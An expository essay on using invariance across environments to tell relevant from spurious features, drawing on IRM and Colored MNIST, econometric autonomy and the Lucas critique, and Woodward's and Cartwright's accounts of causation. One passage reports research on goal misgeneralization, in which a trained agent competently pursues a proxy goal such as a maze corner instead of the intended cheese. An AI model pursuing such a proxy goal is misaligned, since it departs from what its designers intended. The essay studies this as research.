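# Using invariance across environments to separate relevant from spurious learned features

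## The problem of relevant and spurious features

A machine-learning model learns to predict a target, such as the kind of animal in a photograph, from examples labelled with the right answer. Training favours any feature of the input that helps the prediction, regardless of why it helps. Some of these features stop being predictive on new data. One proposed way to identify them is to compare data from several sources and keep only the features whose relationship to the target is the same in every source. This is difficult because the learner has data from only a few sources, but the model must work on data from others.

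The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to distinguish cows from camels using labelled photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, and then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

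The thought experiment came from real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image recognizer labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. They then trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those cameras and 41% of pictures from nine cameras it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the classifier still did worse on unseen cameras even with most of the background removed.

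Newer models show a similar drop, though its cause is less certain. CounterAnimal, a test set that *SwordBench* (2026) describes, groups photographs of 45 kinds of animal by whether the background is usual or unusual for that animal, such as grass for a polar bear. Models of the CLIP family, which match images with text, do significantly worse on the photographs with unusual backgrounds. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for two of these models the gap, about 10% and 6%, hardly changed after a procedure that isolates the animal from its surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most failures to confusion between similar species, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah. A drop in accuracy in a new setting is therefore only weak evidence that a model relied on the background.

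### Environments and risk

An environment is a setting or source of data, such as a country, a hospital or a single camera, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and targets Y. The training environments are those the learner has data from, and "all environments" means the wider set in which the predictor must work. A representation Φ is a function that turns a raw input into features, and a classifier turns those features into a prediction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) suggests Ireland and India as two environments for the cow problem. Most pictures of cows from Ireland show grass, while many more of those from India show city streets. A good representation might discard the background colour.

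The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected error there. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training method, pools the data and minimizes the average error. Worst-case risk is the largest expected error over all environments under consideration. A classifier that relies on the background can have a low average error but a very high worst-case risk if it also has to work on a beach. The learner cannot compute the worst-case risk directly because it has no data from most of these environments.

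The standard practice of shuffling data before splitting it also destroys some of the evidence that could help separate relevant from spurious features. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwritten digits from 2,000 Census Bureau employees for its training set and from 500 high school students for its test set, according to *Cold Case* (2019). *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts an early comparison of 46 classifiers in which the students' digits proved significantly harder. The makers of MNIST, a benchmark drawn from this collection, then mixed the two groups before splitting the data into training and test sets, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

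Shuffling is reasonable because most learning algorithms assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but it can hide differences between environments. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's. Comparing the two sets shows that the association between cows and grass varies. If the sets are pooled in equal parts, the figure becomes 85%. Splitting the pool at random doesn't recover the difference, because both parts follow the same distribution and have about 85% of their cows on grass. Grass then looks as dependable a feature as the shape of the animal.

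### A cause and an effect of the target

Causal models offer an explanation of why some relations hold steady while others move. A structural equation model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

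The equations form the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, where the target Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged, which produces a new environment. For instance, holding X₂ at zero replaces the equation for X₂ and doesn't affect X₁ or Y. The set of all environments here contains those produced by every intervention that creates no causal loop, preserves the expected value of Y given its causes, and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range.

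Now take two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, and fit Y by least squares in each.

| Variables in the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, keeps the same weight across environments. ERM on data pooled equally from the environments gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, because X₂ is a much better predictor in training. The mean squared error of this mixture is about 0.94, against 15 for X₁ alone. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, the pooled predictor outputs roughly 937,500 while Y stays near zero, and the error grows without limit as X₂ increases. The predictor that uses only X₁ still misses by no more than the noise in Y, and it is the only one with a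 finite worst-case risk.

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) make the general point that predictions from a causal model usually work as well under interventions as without them, while those from a non-causal model can go badly wrong. But stability alone does not make a predictor useful, since one that ignores both variables and always answers zero is equally stable across the two training environments.

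### Three kinds of invariance

Researchers have used "invariant" to mean at least three different conditions on a feature. The three-variable model distinguishes them. The table shows which conditions the cause and the effect satisfy when σ² changes from 10 to 20.

| What stays the same across environments | Cause X₁ | Effect X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the feature | No | No |
| The distribution of the feature given the target | No | Yes |
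| The expected target given the feature | Yes | No |

Here, invariance has the sense given in the last row. A feature is invariant across a stated set of environments if the expected target given that feature is the same in all of them. In symbols, E[Y | Φ(X) = h] does not depend on the environment, for any feature value h that the environments share. A spurious feature predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target changes in some environment that matters. This definition of invariance is the natural one for prediction because a predictor maps features to the target. If the relation between them stays fixed, one rule can remain the best in every environment.

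Matching the distribution of features across environments is a common strategy in domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from the target environment. Even a perfect match can lead to a classifier that fails on the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on a number line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both environments. A representation that moves the source up by one and the target down by one makes the two sets of features coincide between 0 and 1. But every feature value then has opposite labels in the two environments, so the source and target error rates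 of any classifier using these features add up to one, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong everywhere on the target.

Differences in how often each label occurs cause a separate problem. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the case where half the source examples and nine tenths of the target examples have label 1. Matched features force the classifier to predict 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts 1 half the time and is wrong on at least 40% of the target examples. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general bound showing that when label frequencies differ, aligning the features more closely worsens the combined error.

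Matching the features given the target avoids that problem but creates another. In the three-variable model, it keeps the effect and discards the cause, which is the opposite of what a predictor needs to stay accurate under interventions on X₂. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that, in a different causal model designed for images, the causal features satisfy neither matching condition.

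Wang and Veitch (2022) show in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the other two conditions each fit a different causal structure, and that enforcing the wrong one may increase a model's dependence on spurious factors. One of their examples is screening for diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the disease causes the visible damage. Suppose the damage shows in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every clinic. At a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90% of patients with visible damage have the disease. At a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, only 50% do. A learner that requires the expected target given the feature to be constant across clinics would therefore discard the damage, even though a doctor would look for it and its distribution given disease status is the same at every clinic.

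### The coloured-digits task

To test methods, it helps to know in advance which feature is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore planted one in MNIST. Their task, Colored MNIST, takes each image through these steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label at random in 25% of cases. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
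3. Pick a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but use the opposite colour in a fixed share of cases. The share is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the label noise, a rule that reads the digit perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that reads only the colour is right in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments and in 10% of test cases. Colour is therefore the stronger signal throughout training, and only the difference between 80% and 90% indicates that it is spurious. Without the noise, the digit's shape would predict the label perfectly, and a model would gain nothing by relying on colour instead.

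Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for the colour. Each bit disagrees with the label at a set rate. This simplified task is small enough to analyse by hand.

There is some disagreement about its causal structure. In the procedure that generates the data, the digit determines the label and the label determines the colour, which is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ again. Wang and Veitch instead treat the label as the cause of the image. Both descriptions fit the same data as long as the two labels are equally common, but their predictions differ when label frequencies change. If the digit causes the label, a digit from 5 to 9 still means label 1 in 75% of cases, whereas if the label causes the digit, that percentage changes, as it did at the clinics.

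### Three readings of "relevant"

A relevant feature is one the model ought to rely on for the intended task. The "ought" has at least three readings. A feature may count as relevant because it causes the target, because its relation to the target is stable, or because the designer meant the model to use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 machine-learning papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is the usual one in statistics. Some 44% appealed to whether the correlation generalizes and 36% to whether it is relevant to the task. (Papers could fall under several headings, which also included likeness to human judgment and potential for harm.)

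The readings seem to agree in the example of cows and camels, which is perhaps why it is so popular, but they disagree in other cases. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the relation between tides and brightness is not causal, yet it is stable and useful for prediction.

Even in the three-variable model, stable and causal features coincide only if the set of environments is wide enough. Suppose that the distribution of X₁ can change across environments, but the noise in Y and the equation for X₂ cannot. Then the best weights on X₁ and X₂ together are the same in every environment, and leaving out X₂ would make a predictor less accurate for no gain. X₂ becomes spurious if the set also includes environments that change its equation. No correlation survives every conceivable change of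 distribution, so describing a feature as stable is incomplete without specifying the distributions considered. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them.

Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the designer's intention. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish. Only the fish is relevant, because the list of labels contains "tench" and not "angler". If anglers held up their tench in every collection of photographs, their hands would be a stable cue, but the designer still wouldn't want the model to use it.

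The same ambiguity arises for agents, programs that learn which actions to take by trial and reward. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that earned reward in training but is not the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to a classifier's use of unreliable features. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only when the training feedback was correct and the system is still capable of pursuing the intended goal, which excludes agents that get stuck or act at random. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is then a proxy goal that earns almost as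 much reward as going to the cheese. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing level, a training situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour. If training contains no such mazes, the reward does not favour going to the cheese over going to the corner.

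## Autonomy in econometrics

Economists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They can rarely experiment on a national economy, so they must learn from a single history in which prices, incomes and policies all moved together. An equation fitted to that history may predict well for years and then fail when a government changes its policy. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo worked out which equations should still hold after such a change. They called this property autonomy, the degree to which a relation would continue to hold under hypothetical changes in the rest of the system.

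Frisch saw early on that observing an undisturbed system provides very little information about it. In a 1930 letter to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which Bjerkholt (2001) quotes in *Tracing Haavelmo's steps from Confluence Analysis to the Probability Approach*, he considered an economy with as many equations as variables. If the equations hold exactly, the variables stay at a single solution, so the economist has only one data point, which cannot determine the constants in the equations. The constants can be recovered, if at all, only when some outside influence varies.

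According to Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, in *Frisch and the Probability Approach*, by 1936 Frisch was explaining the difference between "structural" and "confluent" relations to colleagues at a meeting in Oxford. Two years later he used the distinction against Jan Tinbergen, who had fitted equations to data on the business cycle in his work for the League of Nations and presented them as a test of theories of the cycle. In a memorandum that Hendry and Morgan (1995) later published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch praised the work highly but denied that it was a test. He wrote that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that relations found by fitting curves were of the same kind as those in the theories.

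### The car and the throttle

Haavelmo (1944) gave the first full statement of the idea in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, taking the term and many of the ideas from Frisch's memorandum. He began by observing that economists often find an equation that fits the data well with fewer variables than their theory requires, but then breaks down on new data.

His analogy is a car on a flat, dry road. A tester could record the car's top speed at each throttle position and compile a very accurate table, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the table doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. It has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at once, some of them temporary. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens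 in other parts.

Haavelmo then defined autonomy formally. A structure is a complete system of equations for the economy. Let Ω be a class of structures wide enough that, in any situation that could arise in practice, one of its members roughly describes reality. For a relation A, let ω_A be the subclass of structures in which A holds. Every subclass has a nonnegative size, Ω has a positive size, and a subclass is at least as large as any subclass it contains. The larger ω_A is relative to Ω, the greater the autonomy of A.

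The degree of autonomy depends heavily on how one chooses the sizes. Suppose only three things can change: the road may be flat or hilly, the tyres new or worn, and the engine tuned or untuned. If the throttle table holds in just one of the eight possible structures and all eight have equal weight, its degree of autonomy is 1/8. If each change instead has a weight of 1%, independently of the others, the one structure in which the table holds has a weight of 0.99³, so the table's degree of autonomy is about 0.97. Haavelmo allowed "size" to mean the importance or credibility of a set of structures, but he gave no procedure for assigning it.

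### Confluent relations

Combining two or more relations of a system gives a confluent relation. Haavelmo held that its autonomy is usually lower than that of the relations behind it and never higher, because it depends on all of them together. (This counts only the structures in which all the original relations hold. The derived equation could happen to hold elsewhere too, but, as he remarked of one case, that would have to follow from another model.)

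In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ of Arjovsky and colleagues, the regression of Y on its effect X₂ is confluent. Its weight, 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), depends on the noise variances in all three equations, so it changes whenever σ² does. The same thing happens in larger systems. If a reform intervenes on one equation, the others still hold. But if an economist has solved the system, writing each variable as a function of outside quantities only, the reform may change every solved equation.

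Haavelmo's main example concerns the demand for a commodity. Let x be consumption per person, p the commodity's price, P an index of the cost of living and R each person's money income. Suppose that the true demand function is

x = a(p/P) + b(R/P) + c + ε,

where a, b and c are constants and ε is a small random term. By assumption, people would behave this way whatever values the two ratios took. For small changes in prices and income, the function is close to a linear equation:

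x = Ap + BR + CP + D.

An economist might therefore fit the linear equation to past data. But suppose that prices and incomes happened to move along regular paths on which

p/P = k₁p + k₂P + k₀ and R/P = m₁R + m₂P + m₀.

Many simple paths satisfy conditions like these. Substituting them into the demand function gives

x = ak₁p + bm₁R + (ak₂ + bm₂)P + (ak₀ + bm₀ + c) + ε.

The equation has the same form as before, but its coefficients now mix people's behaviour (a, b and c) with how prices happened to move (the k's and m's). It may fit better than the linear approximation to the true demand function, because it is exact on these price paths. But it isn't a demand function, and it stops holding as soon as prices take a different path.

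In an invented example of this failure, real income R/P is constant and demand is x = 30 − 10(p/P). Suppose the commodity's price p has always equalled the square of the cost-of-living index P, so that p/P = P. The equation x = 30 − 10P then fits the data perfectly, and the commodity's own price seems not to matter. When P is 1.1 and p is 1.21, people buy 19 units. If a tax then raises p by 10% and P stays the same, the fitted equation still predicts 19 units, but people buy 17.9. More data from before the tax would not reveal the error, because p/P equalled P throughout that period.

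A confluent relation can also be misleading about the direction of an effect. In a model that Haavelmo adapted from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, prices rise when firms invest more than households save, and a higher bank interest rate lowers investment relative to saving. A high enough rate therefore brings prices down. Suppose that for some years banks protect themselves by raising the rate whenever investment exceeds saving. Records from those years would then show interest rates and prices rising and falling together. An official who took this pattern for a law would raise the rate to raise prices, but would push prices down instead.

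### Autonomy and persistence

Persistence is how constant a relation stays under the changes that actually occur, whereas autonomy concerns hypothetical changes. The throttle table is perfectly persistent as long as the car stays on the flat road and the engine doesn't wear out. A relation can also survive most conceivable changes and still break often, if the few changes that break it are common. Haavelmo expected the two properties to go together only where economists had looked for and found relations that would survive the most likely changes. Methods such as IRM measure persistence, because they check whether a relation is constant across training environments, but their users need autonomy.

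Haavelmo made a similar distinction for single factors. The potential influence of a factor is the effect that a change in it would have. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a given dataset comes from it. A factor that stayed constant has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, point out that this does no harm when a model simulates the economy with that factor still constant, but is a serious difficulty when someone wants to know what would happen if a policy changed the factor.

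Autonomy is relative to a class of changes, and it comes in degrees. Any system of relations might follow from a more basic one that would hold under still more changes, a point the philosopher James Woodward later used in his account of causation. Mathematics cannot identify the basic system, because a solved system describes the movements of the variables just as well as the original equations do. Haavelmo wrote that building systems of autonomous relations "is an art", and in the interest-rate example he saw no formal method for deciding which equation to use. The choice requires knowledge of the economy and realistic assumptions about what might change in it.

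If a relation breaks when a policy changes, it is not autonomous with respect to that change. The demand example shows that a relation can fit the data perfectly and still fail completely under a new price policy. A long record of stability shows only that a relation has held under the changes that have happened. To conclude that it will hold under other changes, an economist has to judge which structures belong in Ω, and past data cannot determine which ones do.

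Haavelmo (2015) points out in *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a 1954 conference paper published only after his death, that a relation may be autonomous and yet never show up as a regression in the data. Suppose that a buyer's demand is y = ap plus random influences, and that the government plans to fix the price p. The government needs to know a. In an ordinary market, however, outside events such as newspaper reports of a threat of war affect both the price that sellers set and the amount that people buy. If an event w changes the price by kw and directly changes demand by hw, the slope of the regression of y on p is a + hk·Var(w)/Var(p). This slope changes when the news becomes more volatile, even though a stays the same.

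One can still recover a if the seller's price also depends on yesterday's price, which is unrelated to today's news. Dividing how much y varies with yesterday's price by how much p does gives a. But this requires a model of how the data arose. Looking for a constant expected target given the feature would not recover a, because a hidden cause affects both the feature and the target. Haavelmo advised against forcing data into "an alien model".

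### From the Cowles Commission to the Lucas critique

Haavelmo's work reached other economists mainly through the Cowles Commission, an American research group that published two influential volumes on econometrics in 1950 and 1953. *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (Hoover, 2012) finds that its members mostly adopted his treatment of simultaneous equations. They relied on economic theory to recover the original equations from the data, and later economists doubted that the theory was reliable enough for this. Jacob Marschak discussed autonomy in the 1953 volume, but economists largely neglected it for the next two decades.

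The word "autonomy" acquired a second sense. In a discussion at an econometrics conference, the statistician Wold explained that Frisch had meant a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans, a leading member of the Commission, meant a relation that one can take out of one model and put into another.

The topic returned to prominence in 1976 with Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. His targets were the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. He wrote such a model as

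y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, ε stands for random shocks and θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an analyst puts each in turn into x and keeps θ fixed. But θ summarizes how people and firms make decisions, and these depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy gives them reason to decide differently, so θ changes as well.

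One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits assuming that firms expected each one to be permanent. Suppose the credit is 10% of the price of a machine, the cost of capital is 14% a year and machines depreciate by 15% a year. A firm that buys now saves 10 cents on the dollar, which is worth 11.4 cents in next year's money. If the credit is permanent, new machines will be just as cheap next year, which lowers the value of the remaining 85% of the machine by 8.5 cents and leaves a net gain of 2.9 cents. If the credit is certain to end within the year, the firm keeps the full 11.4 cents.

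Firms also have a reason to wait while there is no credit. If the chance of one next year is one in five, a machine bought today carries an expected loss of 1.7 cents. Introducing a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five therefore changes the incentive to invest by 13.1 cents, about 4.5 times the figure for a permanent credit. For a credit that came and went almost every year, the ratio would be about 7. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays. The standard method could still be wrong by a factor of several. In Haavelmo's terms, its investment equation was confluent because it combined the technology of production with a particular belief about tax policy.

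Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over a few quarters. Forecasters kept re-estimating them and adjusting them to recent errors, so a slow drift in θ did little damage. But he denied that this success was any evidence about the effects of a new policy. He thought economists might be able to estimate how θ depends on the policy rule if the government follows a fixed rule that people understand, but that no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced measures.

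### Did the structural parameters prove stable?

The Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high, was an obvious test case for the critique. In the model Lucas used, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. If inflation is normally 2%, a year of 4% raises output, but if 4% becomes the norm, firms come to expect it and the gain disappears. The curve should therefore shift when a central bank changes its policy in a way that people notice.

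In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, sharply changed its policy to fight inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the new policy had directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it had directly affected the term structure, the relation between interest rates on loans of different lengths. A relation that could shift in principle may thus hold for some years after a large policy change, and economists can't tell from the general argument which relations will.

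Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from what they took to be deeper parameters, which describe people's preferences and the technology of production. Such parameters are "structural" in Leonid Hurwicz's sense if they are invariant to interventions, including shocks by nature. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) tested this by estimating a model of the US economy in which the parameters could drift over time and people knew about the drift and took it into account.

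The Federal Reserve's response to inflation became markedly stronger after Volcker's appointment, as earlier studies had found. This is a change of policy, so it doesn't count against the model. But the parameters for price and wage rigidity also changed, indicating lower rigidity when inflation was high and higher rigidity when it was low. The model used a common assumption, due to Guillermo Calvo, that a firm has a fixed probability of being able to reset its price each period. If that probability changes with inflation, it isn't safe to hold it fixed when comparing policies that would change inflation.

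Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge that the evidence has limits. They had only 184 quarterly observations, so their estimates are fairly imprecise. They also assumed that the size of the random shocks stayed constant, so a change in that size could look like drift in the other parameters.

Drift may also come from the model rather than from people's behaviour. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez constructed an artificial economy with two generations, young and old, whose patience never changes. If an economist fits a model with a single household that lives forever to this economy, the estimate of patience varies with the age mix of the population. They suspected that the price parameters drift for a similar reason, and suggested models in which a firm's decision to change its price depends on the state of the economy.

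## Invariance in the philosophy of causation

The philosopher James Woodward took up Haavelmo's idea of autonomy and built a general account of causation and explanation on it. Many philosophers had held that an explanation must appeal to a law of nature, by which they meant a generalization without exceptions. Biology and economics have few laws of this kind, yet they seem to explain things. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, proposed a different requirement. A generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. (An invariant feature, in the sense defined earlier, needs only a constant expected target across a set of environments.)

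The ideal gas law meets this requirement. We can use it to work out what the pressure in a sealed container would have been at another temperature. By contrast, the generalization "all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant" has no exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Mr. Jones isn't pregnant, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

### What counts as an intervention

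A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. An experimenter who changed the reading by changing the air pressure would see the storms change too, and would learn nothing about whether one causes the other. Woodward instead has the experimenter use a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then drive a nail through the dial to hold it there. The correlation between readings and storms then disappears.

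On a structural equation model, an intervention replaces an equation. Woodward instead describes the process that makes the change. In the later version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, an intervention I on a variable X, with respect to a possible effect Y, has to meet four conditions:

1. I alone determines the value of X and overrides its usual causes.
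2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

In a drug trial, X is taking the drug and Y is recovery. The trial violates condition 2 if patients recover faster because knowing they are getting the drug makes them more hopeful. It violates condition 3 if doctors give the drug to the healthiest patients, and condition 4 if the ward also improves the diet of everyone who takes it. It doesn't violate the conditions if the drug kills bacteria, because that is how the drug causes recovery.

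None of these conditions mentions people, so a natural event can be an intervention. The conditions are stated in terms of causes, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but points out that they don't presuppose that X causes Y, so an experimenter can still use them to find out whether it does. The experimenter does need to know about other causal relations, such as what else affects recovery.

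### Invariance over a limited range

A spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, but this rule fails if the spring is stretched until it deforms or breaks, or if the temperature is extreme. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that the rule still explains the force at a given extension, provided it would also hold at some other extensions. The explanation is shallow because the rule holds over a narrow range. A theory of the spring's material would hold under more interventions and explain more. A relation must therefore hold under at least one intervention to count as invariant, and beyond that minimum, invariance is a matter of degree.

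The same goes for Mendel's rule that each gene of a pair ends up in half of an organism's sex cells. Some genes violate the rule, and it holds as widely as it does only because natural selection favoured it. But a biologist can use it to explain how gene frequencies change in a population if it would still hold there when the frequencies or the fitness of the genes changed. For Woodward, it doesn't matter that the rule fails in other populations, whereas IRM would count a failure in another environment against a relation.

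Haavelmo had to assign sizes to sets of structures before he could compare degrees of autonomy. Woodward doesn't need to do this when one range of interventions contains another. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates the comparison with a pair of models, given here with simple numbers. In one, Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + V, where U and V are noise. Substituting for Y in the second equation gives the other model's equation for Z, Z = 2X + (U + V). The two models fit the same data equally well. But if the first is the true one, an intervention that sets Y will change Z, while the substituted equation implies that it won't. And if something halves the effect of X on Y, Z = X + Y + V still holds, but the 2 in the substituted equation has to become 1.5.

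Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, makes this comparison for a larger system. The substituted equations hold under only some of the interventions under which the original equations hold, so the originals are more invariant by any sensible measure. This doesn't help to rank two relations if each holds under some changes that the other doesn't.

### Stability under changed background conditions

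Every relation survives some changes. Woodward's example is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit or China had had other leaders, because these changes affect only background conditions, meaning variables that the generalization doesn't mention. But it would not survive an intervention on its own variables, since putting a penny into the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime.

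The philosopher Sandra Mitchell proposed ranking generalizations by their stability, roughly how far the conditions they depend on stay the same across space and time. She places a statement about the coins in someone's pocket at one end of a continuum and the conservation of mass-energy at the other. Woodward objects that a relation can be extremely stable without being causal. All regions of space have a background radiation of 2.7 kelvin, left over from the early universe, but if someone could warm the radiation in one region, the other regions would not change. Conversely, a rule about how one type of neural circuit responds to stimulation can be causal even if few organisms have that circuit.

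Brian Skyrms calls a probability resilient if it hardly changes when one takes further facts from some list into account. Suppose a storm follows a falling barometer 80% of the time, and the figure stays between 77% and 83% in every season and region. This probability is highly resilient with respect to season and region, even though moving the barometer's dial has no effect on the weather. Woodward thinks that neither stability nor resiliency can separate explanatory generalizations from the rest.

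A learner that finds the same relation between barometer readings and storms in data from ten towns has therefore found stability in Mitchell's sense. It would have evidence about interventions only if someone had tampered with the barometers in one of the towns.

### Cartwright's theorems

Woodward argued for his account mainly with examples. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), Nancy Cartwright asked whether one can prove that invariance is a mark of causation. She found that the answer depends on how one defines "intervention", "invariance" and "correct causal claim", and that some combinations make the thesis false. Her proofs cover only deterministic systems with linear equations, and they start from these premises:

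- Every causal law gives a true equation, though a true equation need not be a causal law.
- Nothing causes itself, and no two quantities cause each other.
- An effect has only one set of coefficients for a given set of causes.
- Replacing a cause in a law by its own causes gives another causal law.
- Such replacements can bring any two causal laws for the same effect into the same form.
- Quantities have a functional relation only if it follows from the causal laws.

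The first theorem concerns changes in the laws. To test whether an equation is invariant in a quantity q, one considers systems in which q has some fixed value. These systems lack the laws that determined q in the original system and the derived laws that run from q's causes through q to its effects, but are otherwise the same as the original. The equation is invariant in q if it remains true in all of these systems, whatever the value of q. Cartwright proves that a true equation is a causal law, with the right coefficients, if and only if it is invariant in all the variables on its right-hand side, singly and in any combination.

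It follows almost immediately that causal laws pass the test, because the test systems keep the laws in question. Proving that only causal laws pass takes more work. By the last premise, a true equation that is not a causal law must follow from some combination of causal laws. She shows by induction that any such combination needs a law that one of the test systems removes. For instance, if the barometer reading and the severity of storms both equal the air pressure, in suitable units, then they also equal each other. But deriving this requires the law for the reading, which the nail in the dial removes.

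Her second set of theorems keeps the laws fixed and varies only the values of the quantities. It also assumes that each quantity has a cause of its own that can take any value regardless of the others, and that the quantities have a joint probability distribution. Invariance is useless as a test here because every true equation stays true as long as the laws do. Suppose the reading is B = A + u and the storm is S = A + v, where A is the air pressure and u and v are separate causes. Then S = B − u + v always holds, even though the reading doesn't cause the storm.

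Cartwright therefore proposes a test of prediction instead. The researcher varies the separate cause of each right-hand variable in turn, holds all other outside causes fixed, and checks whether the effect changes by the predicted amount. A regression equation has the correct causal coefficients if and only if it passes this test for every right-hand variable. If the right-hand variables affect one another, the researcher must know how in order to apply the test. If a researcher has a complete set of hypotheses about these variables and all the predicted changes are right, then all the hypotheses are correct.

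The requirement to hold all other outside causes fixed is essential because a wrong equation can otherwise pass the test. Suppose a hidden quantity raises both q₁ and q₂ one for one, and that the hidden quantity and the separate causes of q₁ and q₂ are independent and have equal variances. Regressing q₂ on q₁ gives a slope of ½. If only the separate cause of q₁ rises by one, the regression predicts a rise of ½ in q₂, but q₂ doesn't move, which exposes the error. If the hidden quantity also rises by one, however, q₁ rises by two and q₂ by one, as the regression predicts.

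Cartwright concedes that this makes the result hard to use, because a researcher would have to know the outside causes of factors that nobody has identified. Choosing the changes at random helps, but coincidences can still occur. In *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, Kawalec (2013) criticizes the first theorem, arguing that some correct causal laws fail the test under a more constrained notion of intervention, and that the step from invariance to causal correctness relies heavily on modelling assumptions. The first theorem also requires invariance in every test system. Two or three training environments supply at most a few of these systems, so an equation that holds in all the training environments may still not be causal.

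### Can each mechanism change separately?

The theorems are about systems in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same. Modularity is the assumption that each mechanism in a real system can change separately. Woodward gives a reason to expect this. If water and fertilizer affect a plant's height through distinct mechanisms, it should make sense to interfere with one and leave the other alone, even if no one can do so in practice.

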